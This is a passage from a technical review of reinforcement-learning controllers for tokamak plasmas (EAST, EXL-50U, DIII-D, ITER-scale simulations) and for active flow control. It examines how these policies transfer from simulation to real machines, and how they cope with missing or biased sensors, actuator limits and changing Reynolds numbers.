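Some groups train on a much cruder model, RZIP, which treats the plasma as a ring of current that can shift but not change shape. The model is linear and runs very fast. Training a controller for the Chinese tokamak EXL-50U took 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics card.

Wang and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Plasma Shape Control via Isoflux Scheme on Superconductor Tokamak*, used such a model for EAST, a superconducting tokamak in Hefei. They trained their policy around a single plasma state at 250 kA, with random changes in pressure. In the first experiment, the policy reduced the tracking errors quickly, but after 2.06 seconds the current in one coil passed 12.5 kA and the protection system ended the discharge. Wang and Wang attribute this to out-of-distribution data. The policy also had no direct information that a coil was nearing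 its limit, because its inputs were tracking errors and did not include the coil currents.

Wang and Wang then rescaled the X-point error signals and filtered out their slowly varying part. The policy could now control complete discharges, although in one of them another coil overloaded during the final ramp-down. The fix increased the magnetic field error at the X-point several-fold, and they call it provisional. When they raised the plasma current to 350 kA, 40% above the training value, the policy still controlled the plasma, but the shape error was 5.15 cm, compared with 2.18 cm in a complete discharge at the original current.

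The missing physics caused a clearer failure on EXL-50U. In *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on limiter plasmas, which touch a solid surface in the vessel. It controlled such plasmas for up to 650 ms and held their radial position more accurately than the conventional controller did in a comparable discharge. A conventional controller handled the fast vertical motion throughout. But the policies could not fully sustain divertor plasmas, in which an X-point separates the plasma from the wall and guides escaping particles elsewhere.

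Guo and colleagues blame the rigid model, which omits changes in plasma shape and the physics of the X-point. The reward probably contributed too, because it depended only on the plasma's current and position. The trained policy drove four of the six coils meant for divertor shaping to nearly zero current, which did no harm in a limiter plasma. No amount of randomisation within the rigid model would have trained the policy to use those coils for shaping.

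A second EXL-50U experiment, on vertical position alone, went better. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the simulator's equations every 10 ms from measurements of real discharges. Vertical control is a demanding task for a neural network. In a recent series of 251 discharges, 38% ended in disruption, and loss of vertical control accounted for 77% of the identified causes. The learned policy, with its parameters frozen, ran in more than ten discharges and kept the plasma stable during its control periods. In seven representative discharges, its average error was typically 1 to 5 mm, about the same as the conventional controller's, and it used less control effort in the coils.

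Xing and colleagues also tested transfer between discharges, though only in simulation. A policy trained on a reconstruction of one discharge controlled a reconstruction of another, but it did worse than the conventional controller on an error measure that gives more weight to later errors. They then added an integral term, an old and simple remedy for steady differences between a plant and its model. The term accumulates past error, so a persistent offset produces a growing correction. Adding it cut the policy's error measure by 78%, to less than half the conventional controller's.

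*High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control* (2024) describes policies for HL-3, another Chinese tokamak, that were trained in a learned model of the machine. *Plasma Shape Control via Zero-shot Generative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes HL-3 policies trained from records of conventional control.

### Missing sensors and wrong sensors

Training can randomise the sensors as well as the plasma. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for DIII-D to work with missing measurements. At the start of each episode, they switched off each of 114 magnetic sensors with 30% probability and replaced its reading with its running average. The policy received no list of the missing sensors.

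Sorokin and colleagues compared dropout rates entirely in simulation, testing every policy on 120 plasma shapes without the 33 sensors that had been out of use in real DIII-D sessions. Training with 30% dropout doesn't require knowing in advance which sensors will fail, and the resulting policy had a mean shape error of 4.1 cm, modestly higher than the 3.4 cm for a policy trained specifically for those 33 missing sensors.

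Training with 10% dropout gave a mean error of 5.4 cm. At that rate, fewer than one in a million episodes would have 33 missing sensors, so training effectively never included this condition. Training with 50% dropout gave a slightly lower mean error of 3.9 cm, but for some shapes the plasma lost its X-point and ended up against the wall.

The tests on the machine consisted of two discharges with a fixed set of missing sensors, chosen beforehand. The mean shape error was between 2.6 and 3.4 cm, and the plasma stayed in the intended configuration. These tests show that the policy can run without those sensors, but not that it can handle arbitrary failures or a sensor that fails during a discharge.

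In one of the two discharges, however, the X-point was off by 6.91 cm, compared with 2.76 cm when the same policy ran in an independent simulator. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that DIII-D's raw readings may contain a systematic offset. The conventional system's reconstruction program is calibrated to account for it, but the offset would be out-of-distribution for the learned policy. If they are right, slightly wrong readings from working sensors disrupted a policy that can tolerate losing a third of its sensors. The conventional controller was also more accurate in the independent simulator, where its shape error was 1.87 cm and the learned policy's was 4.50 cm for the same target, although engineers had tuned the conventional controller for that operating point.

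### On target according to the reading

A wrong reading may not show up as a tracking error. Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, simulated a plasma on the scale of ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France. Their policy adjusts the plasma current, the beam power and the plasma's elongation to keep the stored thermal energy and the edge safety factor on target. The edge safety factor describes how the magnetic field lines wind around the plasma near its edge, and it helps operators judge how close the plasma is to instability.

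In one test the energy target was 270 MJ. After 100 seconds, Choi and colleagues added a constant bias $b$ to the energy reading that the policy received, so that

$$W_{\text{true}} = W_{\text{read}} - b$$

With a bias of +50 MJ, the policy cut the beam power and the elongation until the reading settled at about 273 MJ, when the true energy was about 223 MJ. With a bias of −50 MJ, it raised both, and the reading settled at about 268 MJ while the true energy was about 318 MJ. In both runs, the reading and the safety factor were within 5% of their targets, but the true energy missed its target by 17% or 18%.

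The test is good evidence for Choi and colleagues' claim that the policy responds to feedback and has not just memorised a setting for each target. But it also shows that the tracking error can be small while the plasma's actual stored energy is off target. If this machine had a limit of 300 MJ, the second run would have exceeded it while the display read 268 MJ. This problem is not specific to neural networks, since an integral term like the one on EXL-50U would also drive a biased reading to its target. Detecting the bias requires a second measurement, or an equation that relates the stored energy to another quantity.

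### The same policy under different turbulence models

Choi and colleagues also changed the plant without retraining the policy. They replaced the formula for turbulent heat transport and altered the density, the conditions near the plasma's edge and the share of beam power that the plasma absorbs. The table gives the root-mean-square error over both controlled quantities.

| Transport model | Targets inside the trained range | Targets outside it |
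|---|---|---|
| Bohm/gyro-Bohm (used in training) | 3.17% | – |
| Critical-gradient model | 5.32% | 5.25% |
| QLKNN, a neural network fitted to a turbulence code | 4.07% | 5.44% |

These are good results for a policy that was not trained on either of the two new plants. On the training plant, both quantities ended within 5% of the target in 85 of 100 cases. In most of the failures, the plasma current and beam power had reached their upper limits, so the policy had little left to adjust. The two new plants used different sets of targets, so the table is better for comparing columns than rows.

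It is unclear how far this carries over to a real tokamak. All three plants run in one framework, in which a program called TORAX calculates the transport and another called TokaMaker calculates the magnetic geometry. They share the machine's dimensions, the shape of the heating profile and the assumption that lower-level controllers deliver the requested current and shape. An error in any of these would affect all three plants, so comparing their results in the table would not reveal it. The policy also came from a single training run, so we don't know how much another run would have differed.

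### Failures inside the trained range

The most detailed map of where such a policy works comes from a simulation of EAST. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, trained a policy to carry out the first part of a discharge. The policy starts with a small plasma of about 41 kA touching the inner wall. It raises the current and density, enlarges the plasma and forms two X-points, then has to hold this diverted plasma until 1.2 seconds have passed.

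Each training episode used targets drawn uniformly from fixed ranges, such as 200 to 350 kA for the plasma current. Adishchev and colleagues tested the finished policy on 1,024 scenarios with targets spread evenly over the same ranges.

| Target current | Formed a diverted plasma | Held it for at least 0.5 s | Held it to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200–250 kA | 100% | 85% | 73% |
| 250–300 kA | 98% | 84% | 74% |
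| 300–350 kA | 59% | 33% | 28% |
| All scenarios | 86% | 67% | 58% |

A third of the training targets came from the top band, so the policy did not lack practice at high currents. Adishchev and colleagues suspect that many of these targets are physically or technically out of reach without external heating, because they squeeze too much current into too small a plasma. They fitted a rule for when a diverted plasma is likely to form: the minor radius $a$ (half the plasma's width), in centimetres, has to satisfy

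$$a > 0.204\, I_p - 37.8$$

where $I_p$ is the target current in kiloamperes. At 350 kA this requires a radius of nearly 34 cm, while the training targets went down to 24 cm. If the suspicion is right, no controller could have met some of the targets, and 28% understates how good the policy is.

This explanation does not cover the two lower bands. At 300 kA the rule requires only 23.4 cm, less than the smallest radius in the range. Nearly every scenario formed a diverted plasma, but the policy failed to hold it to the end in about a quarter of them. Adishchev and colleagues consider the control good enough for designing discharges but not for running them in real time.

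Training a controller on a range of targets therefore doesn't prove that it performs well across that range. Some of the targets the designers sampled may be infeasible and others may need more training, and the average reward doesn't distinguish between the two. The sampling range is at most a candidate for the set of departures $D$ in a claim of reliability. Tests by region, like those in the table, can narrow it down, but only for the simulator in which they were run.

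## Tokamak controllers trained on records of past discharges

The equations used to train magnetic controllers do not predict when a plasma will become unstable, or how its temperature and rotation vary from core to edge. Physicists have codes that predict these things, but they are too slow for control and often too inaccurate. Several groups have therefore trained controllers for the DIII-D tokamak in surrogate models fitted to records of its past discharges.

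### How well the physics codes predict

Seo and colleagues point out that the massive simulations needed to predict a tearing instability from first principles cannot run during a discharge. Heat transport codes are also slow. In *Cross-verification and validation of tokamak plasma evolution models*, Abbate, Fable and colleagues (2023) ran two standard codes on 219 DIII-D discharges, simulating 900 ms of each. Each run took hours, and both codes converged in only 45% of cases.

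In *Validating physics-based (ASTRA/TRANSP), data-driven (D3D+AUG), and physics+data hybrid models*, Abbate, Fable and colleagues compared the physics-based codes ASTRA and TRANSP with a simple benchmark that takes the temperature measured near the edge and assumes it rises exponentially towards the core. Over more than 100 discharges, the codes were not statistically significantly more accurate than the benchmark. A neural network fitted to records of past discharges did over 20% better than such benchmarks.

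The network lost this advantage outside its data. When Abbate and colleagues trained it on plasma currents below 0.9 MA and tested it above 1.3 MA, it did worse than simply assuming that the temperatures never change. So did the physics models. With training data up to 1.2 MA, the network was about as good as that assumption. Adding records from a second tokamak didn't help, but a weighted average did, with about 70% of the weight on the network and the rest on physics-based predictors. (A team on TCV has also combined physics with records, to plan how to ramp plasmas down.)

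### Avoiding tearing instabilities

Fusion output rises with plasma pressure, but high pressure tends to make tearing more likely. Seo and colleagues trained a network on DIII-D records to predict two numbers 25 ms ahead: the normalised pressure $\beta_N$, and a "tearability" $T$ between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely a tearing instability is. They then trained a policy in this surrogate. The policy reads five profiles, including density, temperature and rotation, and sets the total power of the neutral beams and the triangularity of the plasma's cross-section. Its reward is

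$$R = \begin{cases} \beta_N & \text{if } T < k \\ k - T & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $k = 0.5$ and $\beta_N = 2$, the reward falls from 2 to roughly zero as $T$ crosses 0.5. The policy therefore learns to raise the pressure while keeping $T$ just below the threshold. In each training step, the surrogate started from a recorded plasma state and predicted only 25 ms ahead, so its errors had little chance to compound.

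A reference plasma under conventional control at $\beta_N = 2.3$ developed a tearing instability at 2.6 seconds and disrupted half a second later. Seo and colleagues then ran one discharge with each of three policies trained with different thresholds.

| Threshold $k$ | Behaviour | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Kept $T$ below 0.2 until 5 s and often cut the beam power to its lower bound | Large instability at 5.5 s, then disruption |
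| 0.5 | Kept $T$ just below the threshold | Lasted to the planned end |
| 0.7 | Raised the pressure harder early on, and $T$ stayed around 0.7 after 3.5 s | Lasted to the planned end |

Only the most cautious policy failed. Analysis after the discharge showed that the surrogate could predict the instability about 300 ms before the disruption, and the policy commanded a further reduction in beam power. But the power was already at a lower bound, which the operators had set to keep the plasma in H-mode. Training had not included this bound.

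The policy had in effect trained on one plant and run on another:

$$\text{training: } x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k) \qquad\quad \text{machine: } x_{k+1} = f\big(x_k, \max(u_k, u_{\min})\big)$$

Once the requested power $u_k$ is below $u_{\min}$, lowering it further has no effect, which breaks the feedback loop through the beams. During training, power could always be cut further at that point, so the policy did not need to keep some in reserve or change the plasma's shape earlier. The low threshold made this worse because it led the policy to cut power often and therefore run at the bound much of the time. Nobody knows whether a further cut would have saved the plasma, because lower pressure can also destabilise it.

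The failure came from combining a reasonable protective limit with a policy that did what its training rewarded. Designers can prevent this particular failure by applying the same limit in the surrogate and letting the policy observe how close each actuator is to its limits. The EAST policy that overloaded a coil also lacked this kind of information.

Over the whole session, all but one of the discharges before the policy took control disrupted, compared with two afterwards. This comparison somewhat overstates the policy's benefit, because the first group includes discharges in which tearing began before the policy was due to take over. The second disruption under the policy followed an unrelated, sudden loss of plasma current control. Tearability jumped above the threshold and the policy brought it back down, but the plasma later disrupted for lack of current. Seo and colleagues count this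 as evidence of robustness, and it is some evidence, although the tearability values come from the surrogate itself. They also checked that the controlled discharges were not far out in the distribution of the training data, so the successes are little evidence of how the policy would perform on plasmas that are.

### A trigger the predictor could not detect

*Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers* (Rothstein, Seo and colleagues) describes a second controller, which combines a learned predictor with a simple rule. DIII-D has several gyrotrons, which heat the plasma with microwaves and can also drive current in it. When the predicted probability of tearing passes 10%, the controller redirects the first gyrotron from its usual task to the surface where the instability would form. At 20% it redirects the second, according to *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*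 (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025).

In *Interpreting AI for Fusion*, Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues (2025) trained the predictor on 6,050 discharges, 1,476 of which had tearing instabilities. The predictor was right in nine of 11 experimental discharges. In three of these, the controller redirected the microwaves and avoided tearing under conditions that had previously led to it.

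Both misses occurred at a lower plasma current, where an instability with a finer structure triggered the tearing. Such instabilities barely flatten the profiles the predictor uses. They show up in magnetic fluctuations, but Farre-Kaga and colleagues had left those signals out of the inputs because they had used them to label the training data. More records of the same kind might not have prevented the misses, since the inputs contained little information about the trigger.

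### Controlling the rotation profile

Plasma in a tokamak usually rotates faster in the core than at the edge, and the shape of this rotation profile affects stability. Conventional controllers regulate the average rotation. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to control the whole profile through beam power, beam torque, gas and microwave heating.

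Sonker and colleagues fitted an ensemble of 25 recurrent networks to about 18,000 discharges, each network to a different random resampling of the records. For every simulated discharge, they used one of the 25 networks to simulate the tokamak. This is domain randomisation in which the range of simulated tokamaks comes from differences between the networks. They assume that the real tokamak lies within that range, which may not hold if all 25 networks share an error.

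Sonker and colleagues compared 13 learning methods on simulated versions of three past discharges. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm with no penalty for uncertainty, had the lowest tracking error, at 29.5. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which penalises commands that the records don't support, had an error of 80.8, and MOPO, which subtracts a pessimism penalty from the reward, had an error of 84.6. Sonker and colleagues conclude that conservative penalties made policies too cautious for this task. But two other methods that guard against uncertainty, EDAC and MOBILE, had errors of 32.1 and 33.0, close to PPO's.

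The bigger problem is that the test environment used to score the methods was the average prediction of the same 25 networks in which PPO had trained. A policy that exploited errors common to these networks would have scored well, and avoiding poorly known states would not have raised its score. The scores therefore don't establish which method would work best on the tokamak, where only the PPO policy ran.

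### What changes in the RL4F benchmark

Bao, Sonker and colleagues (2026) introduced RL4F, a public benchmark that separates training from scoring, in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion*. It covers the profiles of rotation, density, temperature and pressure. They fitted a reference model to about 18,000 real discharges, then replayed the recorded commands of 5,882 discharges through it to generate artificial records. Each method trains only on these records and must fit any surrogate it uses to them. The reference model then scores the trained policies on 300 held-out discharges.

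The order of the methods differs considerably between the table's two columns, which show errors for rotation (lower is better). The columns use different test discharges, so only the order within each column is meaningful.

| Method | Error in the rotation study | Error in RL4F |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 29.5 | 9.4 |
| EDAC | 32.1 | 13.3 |
| MOBILE | 33.0 | 26.9 |
| RAMBO | 40.1 | 8.0 |
| COMBO | 51.5 | 8.1 |
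| CQL | 80.8 | 13.6 |
| MOPO | 84.6 | 8.7 |

MOPO went from second worst to third best, and MOBILE from third best to worst. Bao and colleagues tuned each method's settings, including the size of MOPO's penalty, separately for each task, which may explain part of the change. The order also depends on the task. RAMBO had the lowest error for rotation but the highest for density and temperature. Neither study establishes whether pessimism helps or hurts in general.

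RL4F still tests policies in a learned model. On held-out real discharges, the reference model explains only about 45% of the variance in the main component of the rotation profile. A surrogate fitted to the artificial records explains 91% of the variance in that component on held-out artificial data. The artificial records are evidently much easier to learn from than real ones, probably because a single fixed model generated them all. Bao and colleagues warn that good results in RL4F do not replace validation on a real device.

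### Smooth signals in training, noisy signals on the machine

The PPO policy controlled one DIII-D discharge, starting at 1.5 seconds. When the rotation target dropped at 3 seconds, the policy slightly reduced the torque and let in much more gas. The rotation fell towards the new target, but a consistent offset remained. After the target changed again at 4.5 seconds, the rotation near the core jumped, then moved back towards the target at about 5.2 seconds without any contribution from the policy. The cause of the jump is unknown. Sonker and colleagues looked for tearing and for large sawtooth events, which are sudden collapses in the core, but found no clear evidence of either.

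The same policy tracked its targets well in the surrogate. Sonker and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the signals. The surrogate was trained on profiles that an offline program, Zipfit, reconstructs after a discharge. During a discharge, the policy receives noisier profiles that a neural network, RTCAKENN, estimates in real time. The function $h$ from state to measurement had therefore changed, even if every sensor worked. Training a surrogate directly on the real-time signals failed because they were too noisy.

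In a follow-up, *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026) kept the surrogate on the smooth signals and added a converter, a network fitted to about 5,000 discharges for which both kinds of signal exist. It turns a smooth profile into a plausible, noisy real-time one. During training, the policy receives the converted signals, while the reward is still calculated from the smooth ones. The new policy also receives a summary of the recent past from the surrogate's internal memory, which helps it distinguish plasmas that look alike but are about to develop differently.

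The table shows the policy's average return, a negative score where zero is perfect. "Recurrent" is the type of ensemble the policies trained in, and "transformer" is a second surrogate that Sonker and colleagues built only for testing.

| Profile and test model | Smooth signals | Real-time-style signals, no converter in training | Real-time-style signals, converter in training |
|---|---|---|---|
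| Rotation, recurrent | −298.5 | −1,032.1 | −405.1 |
| Rotation, transformer | −344.6 | −1,544.4 | −482.4 |
| Electron temperature, recurrent | −148.6 | −353.4 | −246.9 |
| Electron temperature, transformer | −249.9 | −603.5 | −357.0 |

Changing the signals more than tripled the penalty for rotation in the recurrent model. Training with the converter recovered about 85% of the loss for rotation and about 52% for temperature. However, this test favours the converter, because the converter itself produced the real-time-style signals. On held-out real signals, the converter explains about 66% of the variance. A better check compared the policy's commands on recorded real-time signals with its commands on converted signals, and the correlation was 0.968. But this check compares commands one moment at a time, so it doesn't show what happens when differences feed back through the plasma.

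Giving a simple policy the elapsed time as an input improved its rotation score from −383 to −316 in the recurrent model but worsened it from −372 to −418 in the transformer, so at least some of the apparent improvement depended on the model used for scoring. The new policy ranked first in both models, which is more convincing, but the models were trained on the same records and could share the gaps in those records.

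Neither model is reliable for long. The recurrent ensemble explains 94% of the variance one step (20 ms) ahead, averaged over 27 quantities, but only 63% after 20 steps. The experiments on the tokamak lasted at least 2.5 seconds, or 125 steps. (The 94% is hard to compare with the 45% from RL4F, whose model predicts changes from one step to the next. If its score refers to those changes, it is a much harder test than predicting the values themselves.)

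Sonker and colleagues tested the final policies in two real discharges. They divided the root-mean-square error by the average target to get a normalised error.

| Profile | Average target | Root-mean-square error | Average offset | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 139.5 km/s | 27.4 km/s | +10.1 km/s | 0.196 |
| Electron temperature | 1.395 keV | 0.722 keV | +0.561 keV | 0.518 |

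The rotation result is decent, but the temperature result is poor because the typical error was half the target. The reward included a penalty on accumulated error to prevent lasting offsets, yet the average offset still accounts for about 60% of the squared temperature error. The conditions were difficult because the temperature was already rising sharply when the policy took over.

In the rotation discharge, the measured rotation spiked at the start, which Sonker and colleagues attribute largely to diagnostic error. The policy cut beam power in response and overshot. They describe the two discharges as demonstrations. They did not run a policy trained without the converter, so the converter's benefit on the machine is still unmeasured.

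### Drift and faults

The records used to train these surrogates cover more than a decade, during which engineers upgraded DIII-D's sensors, actuators and wall, so repeating an old discharge's commands no longer reproduces that discharge. A surrogate trained on the whole archive is therefore fitted partly to data from outdated versions of the machine. Resampling the records 25 times captures only some of this variation, according to the rotation study.

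Drift can also be abrupt. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection Disruption Prediction Starting from First Discharge on Tokamak* (2024) describes a disruption predictor that kept learning from new discharges on EAST. The predictor reconstructs its input signals and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of a coming disruption. After a change in the machine's operating conditions, the errors rose sharply for all samples of the next discharge, so a large error could mean either a coming disruption or a change in operating conditions.

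One response is to correct the surrogate between discharges. Sonker, Capone and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks*, did this for microwave heating, with mirror angles that stay fixed throughout a discharge. There are only a few minutes between discharges, and one discharge provides too little data to retrain a large network. They therefore left the network alone and added a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can learn from a handful of examples. For a proposed setting $z$, it predicts the time until tearing as

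$$\mu(z) = \hat t(z) + k_z^{\top}\,(K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,\Delta$$

where $\hat t(z)$ is the network's prediction and $\Delta$ lists its errors in earlier discharges. The vector $k_z$ measures how similar $z$ is to each earlier setting, $K$ holds the similarities between those settings, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise. Suppose the network predicted 3 seconds and the plasma lasted 2, so that $\Delta = -1$. With $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and a similarity of 1 for an identical setting, the correction there is $-1/1.25 = -0.8$ seconds. For a very different setting the similarity is close to zero, and the prediction reverts to the network's, outdated or not.

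This method found stabilising settings in four of eight live discharges. Sonker and colleagues report a 117% improvement over past discharges with the same configuration, which implies an earlier success rate of about 23%. If the true rate were still 23%, four or more successes in eight would happen by chance about 9% of the time. The result is encouraging, but more discharges are needed to confirm it.

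Actuator faults are a more immediate problem. Gyrotrons and beams both had problems during the session that tested the PPO policy, and Sonker and colleagues call this common. The follow-up study with the converter lists actuator and sensor dropouts among the conditions its training still omits. The sensor dropout that Sorokin and colleagues used for magnetic control is an obvious technique to try, and designers could switch off simulated beams in the same way.

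For now, the software that runs learned controllers on DIII-D handles some faults itself, outside the policy. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* explains that a controller issues no command when one of its inputs fails a check, and warns that inaction can sometimes be more dangerous than a bad action. The software also clamps every command between a minimum and a maximum. This protects the machine, but a policy trained without the clamps can have the same problem as the tearing controller with $k = 0.2$.

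## Flow controllers at new speeds, in new geometries and in wind tunnels

Active flow control changes a flow by adding momentum or energy to it, for example through small jets in a wing or moving flaps at the back of a vehicle. Its usual aims are to reduce drag, steady the forces on a body, or keep the flow attached to a surface. Many studies use synthetic jets, which alternately blow and suck fluid without adding any overall.

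Most learned flow controllers train at one speed around one shape, but cars and aircraft operate at many speeds. Unlike the onset of a plasma instability, the flows in this section obey equations that nobody doubts. The difficulty is that the same equations produce very different flows as the Reynolds number changes:

$$Re = \frac{U L}{\nu}$$

Here $U$ is the flow speed, $L$ the size of the body and $\nu$ the fluid's viscosity divided by its density.

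### When the mechanism changes

Some effects of higher speed are simple changes of scale. Pressures grow roughly with $U^2$, and vortices leave a body at a frequency $f = St\,U/L$, where the Strouhal number $St$ often stays nearly constant. But a higher Reynolds number can move where the flow separates from the surface, make a regular wake chaotic, and change which motions cause most of the drag. A policy may then act on the wrong part of the flow, even if its inputs are scaled well.

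In an early study, *Deep reinforcement learning for flow control exploits different physics for increasing Reynolds-number*, Varela, Suárez and colleagues (2022) trained separate policies at Reynolds numbers of 100, 1,000 and 2,000 to control the flow around a simulated cylinder with one jet at the top and one at the bottom. At 100 and 1,000, the jets pushed slowly against the oscillation of the wake, which lengthened the pocket of recirculating fluid behind the cylinder. At 2,000, the policy pulsed the jets more than four times as fast as the natural vortex shedding. This moved the separation point towards the rear and broke the vortices into smaller ones.

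Varela and colleagues then ran all three policies at a Reynolds number of 2,000. The policy trained at 2,000 cut average drag by 17%. The policy trained at 1,000 cut it by 19%, even though it used the slower strategy, and the policy trained at 100 did not reduce it. Varela and colleagues suggest that 2,000 may be a transitional regime in which both strategies work.

The policy trained at 1,000 cut drag by 19% but left the wake lopsided, with an average lift further from zero and larger lift fluctuations. The reward penalised lift, so the policy trained at 2,000 scored higher overall even though its drag was slightly higher. Varela and colleagues caution that such small differences could reverse with another starting flow.

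### A bluff body from 6 to 36 m/s

The widest speed range in a real flow comes from a wind tunnel experiment at Imperial College London. In *Real-time reinforcement learning for turbulent state-dependent control in a bluff-body wake*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2025) used a 0.6-metre-long Ahmed body, a simplified car shape with a flat back. The policy read 64 pressure sensors on the back and moved two flaps at its side edges 100 times a second.

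The wake behind such a body flips at random between leaning left and right, and it also sheds vortices at a higher frequency. Controllers designed from simplified models of the wake tended to reduce one of these motions but strengthen the other. Zhang and colleagues cite one that centred the wake but strengthened the vortex shedding, so the pressure on the back recovered by only 2%. Another stopped the flipping but amplified faster motions, and drag did not fall.

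Zhang and colleagues trained their policy in the wind tunnel, in about 300 runs of 40 seconds. At 15 m/s, the policy cut drag by 3.64%, compared with 2.00% for the best of three earlier model-based controllers on the same set-up. The flaps used 15.8% of the power saved. Replaying the recorded flap commands without feedback did not reproduce the saving, so the saving depended on the policy responding to the wake.

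For the transfer test, they trained a single policy on records from 15 and 17 m/s and ran it five times at each of a series of speeds from 6 to 36 m/s. It reduced drag across the whole range, with a slightly smaller benefit at the top speed. (The 3.64% belongs to the policy trained at 15 m/s and is not an average over the range.)

One design choice behind this result was to scale the inputs and the reward. The policy received pressure coefficients, and the reward used the drag coefficient:

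$$C_p = \frac{p}{\tfrac12 \rho U^2}, \qquad C_d = \frac{F}{\tfrac12 \rho U^2 A}$$

where $p$ is the measured pressure, $F$ the drag force, $\rho$ the air density and $A$ the area of the back. Raw pressures at 36 m/s are about 36 times those at 6 m/s, but the coefficients are similar. The reason is an energy balance. Drag times speed is the power that the body puts into the flow, and turbulence in the wake dissipates that power. At high Reynolds numbers, the dissipation grows almost exactly with $U^3$, as does the denominator of the drag coefficient multiplied by speed, so $C_d$ stays nearly constant.

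Scaling the pressures does not fix the timing. At a Strouhal number of 0.2, which is in the range where the older controllers amplified the wake, this body would shed about 5.6 vortex pairs a second at 6 m/s and 33 at 36 m/s. With 100 commands a second, the policy has about 18 commands per cycle at the lowest speed but only three at the highest. Zhang and colleagues therefore also gave the policy the Reynolds number as an input:

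$$a = \pi(C_p, Re)$$

where $a$ is the flap command. The policy did change the frequency and strength of its flap movements with speed. But two training speeds only 13% apart can hardly have taught it much about 36 m/s, so the scaled inputs and the feedback itself may deserve most of the credit.

### When the Reynolds number is unknown

Zhang and colleagues' policy requires the wind speed, both to scale the pressures and to calculate the Reynolds number. The speed was easy to determine in a tunnel that held it to within 0.25%, but a vehicle in gusty wind would have to estimate its airspeed. If the estimate were 10% too high, every pressure coefficient would be 17% too small and the Reynolds number 10% too large. The tests from 6 to 36 m/s don't show how well the policy would work with such errors.

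Even the correct Reynolds number does not determine how fast the flaps should move. Suppose engineers put the same policy on a body three times as large, in air moving at a third of the speed. The Reynolds number would be the same, but the vortices would shed nine times more slowly. A policy that had learned to move the flaps fast at that Reynolds number might now move them far too fast. For the policy to transfer to the larger body, engineers would also have to change the control rate, or give the policy the ratio of control rate to flow frequency as an input.

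Some evidence comes from a policy that did not receive the Reynolds number. In *Hypersonic Flow Control*, Mondal and Jagtap (2026) simulated the air intake of an engine flying at Mach 5, five times the speed of sound. Shock waves in the intake compress the air before combustion. If the pressure further back rises too much, it pushes the shocks forward and out of the intake. This event, called unstart, spills air around the engine, cuts thrust and puts large loads on the structure. The policy controls blowing and suction jets to prevent unstart.

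Mondal and Jagtap trained the policy at a Reynolds number of 5 million with 40% of the exit blocked, and tested it at 10 and 15 million. In these tests they also raised the blockage to 50% and added 10% noise to the policy's 15 pressure readings, which were divided by the pressure of the oncoming air. Without control, the intake unstarted almost immediately. With the policy it did not unstart, but the pressure at one of two monitoring points oscillated strongly, and more than in training.

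Three conditions changed at once, so the test can't show how much of the oscillation was due to the Reynolds number. Noise probably caused much of it, since similar oscillations appeared at a Reynolds number of 5 million with the same blockage and noise.

Unstart may also be an unusually favourable case. The basic limit follows from the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. When more air enters than the exit can pass, the shocks have to move. A higher Reynolds number thins the layer of slow air along the walls but leaves this limit largely unchanged. Suction helps by removing some of the air, but less then reaches the engine. The policy also had spare jet capacity, and it used stronger jets at 50% blockage than at 30%. A policy can therefore work without the Reynolds number if the quantity it controls barely depends on it, but the cylinder policy trained at a Reynolds number of 100 shows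 that this condition does not always hold.

Another solution is to make the controller follow a measured property that changes with the flow. Kong and Fresca's cosine law for the rotating cylinder probably still worked at higher Reynolds numbers because it responded to the phase of the vortex shedding, so it sped up and slowed down with the wake.

### One small policy repeated across a surface

Turbulence near a wall forms long streaks of slow and fast fluid, which contribute to friction. These streaks look much the same in many flows if distances are measured in wall units:

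$$y^+ = \frac{y\,u_\tau}{\nu}, \qquad u_\tau = \sqrt{\tau_w/\rho}$$

Here $y$ is the distance from the wall and $\tau_w$ the friction force per unit area. Designers can exploit this similarity by training a policy that sees and controls only a small patch of wall, then using copies of it everywhere:

$$v_{ij} = \pi(o_{ij}) \qquad \text{for every patch } (i,j)$$

where $o_{ij}$ is the flow measured just above a patch and $v_{ij}$ the speed at which that patch blows or sucks. A larger surface needs more copies of the policy but no retraining.

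Guastoni, Rabault and colleagues (2023), in *Deep reinforcement learning for turbulent drag reduction in channel flows*, trained such a policy in a simulated channel so narrow that it held a single slow streak. The policy cut drag by 43% in that channel and by 30% in a larger one at the same Reynolds number, with 4,096 copies of the policy instead of 256. They suggest that the reduction was smaller because the policy's training had not included interactions between streaks.

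That is probably not the whole explanation. Opposition control, a classical method that blows or sucks against the vertical motion measured above the wall, involves no learning, yet its benefit also fell, from 26% to 20%. The larger flow may simply be harder to control. Neither percentage counts the energy needed for blowing and suction, so the net savings would be lower.

In *The HydroGym Reinforcement Learning Platform for Fluid Dynamics*, Lagemann, Mokbel and colleagues (2025) trained policies in a simulated channel and ran them without further training on a simulated wing section. Unlike the channel, the wing has a curved surface and a pressure that varies along it. Friction fell by 38% in the controlled region, and the wing's total drag fell by 11%. The policies did better than both opposition control and steady blowing.

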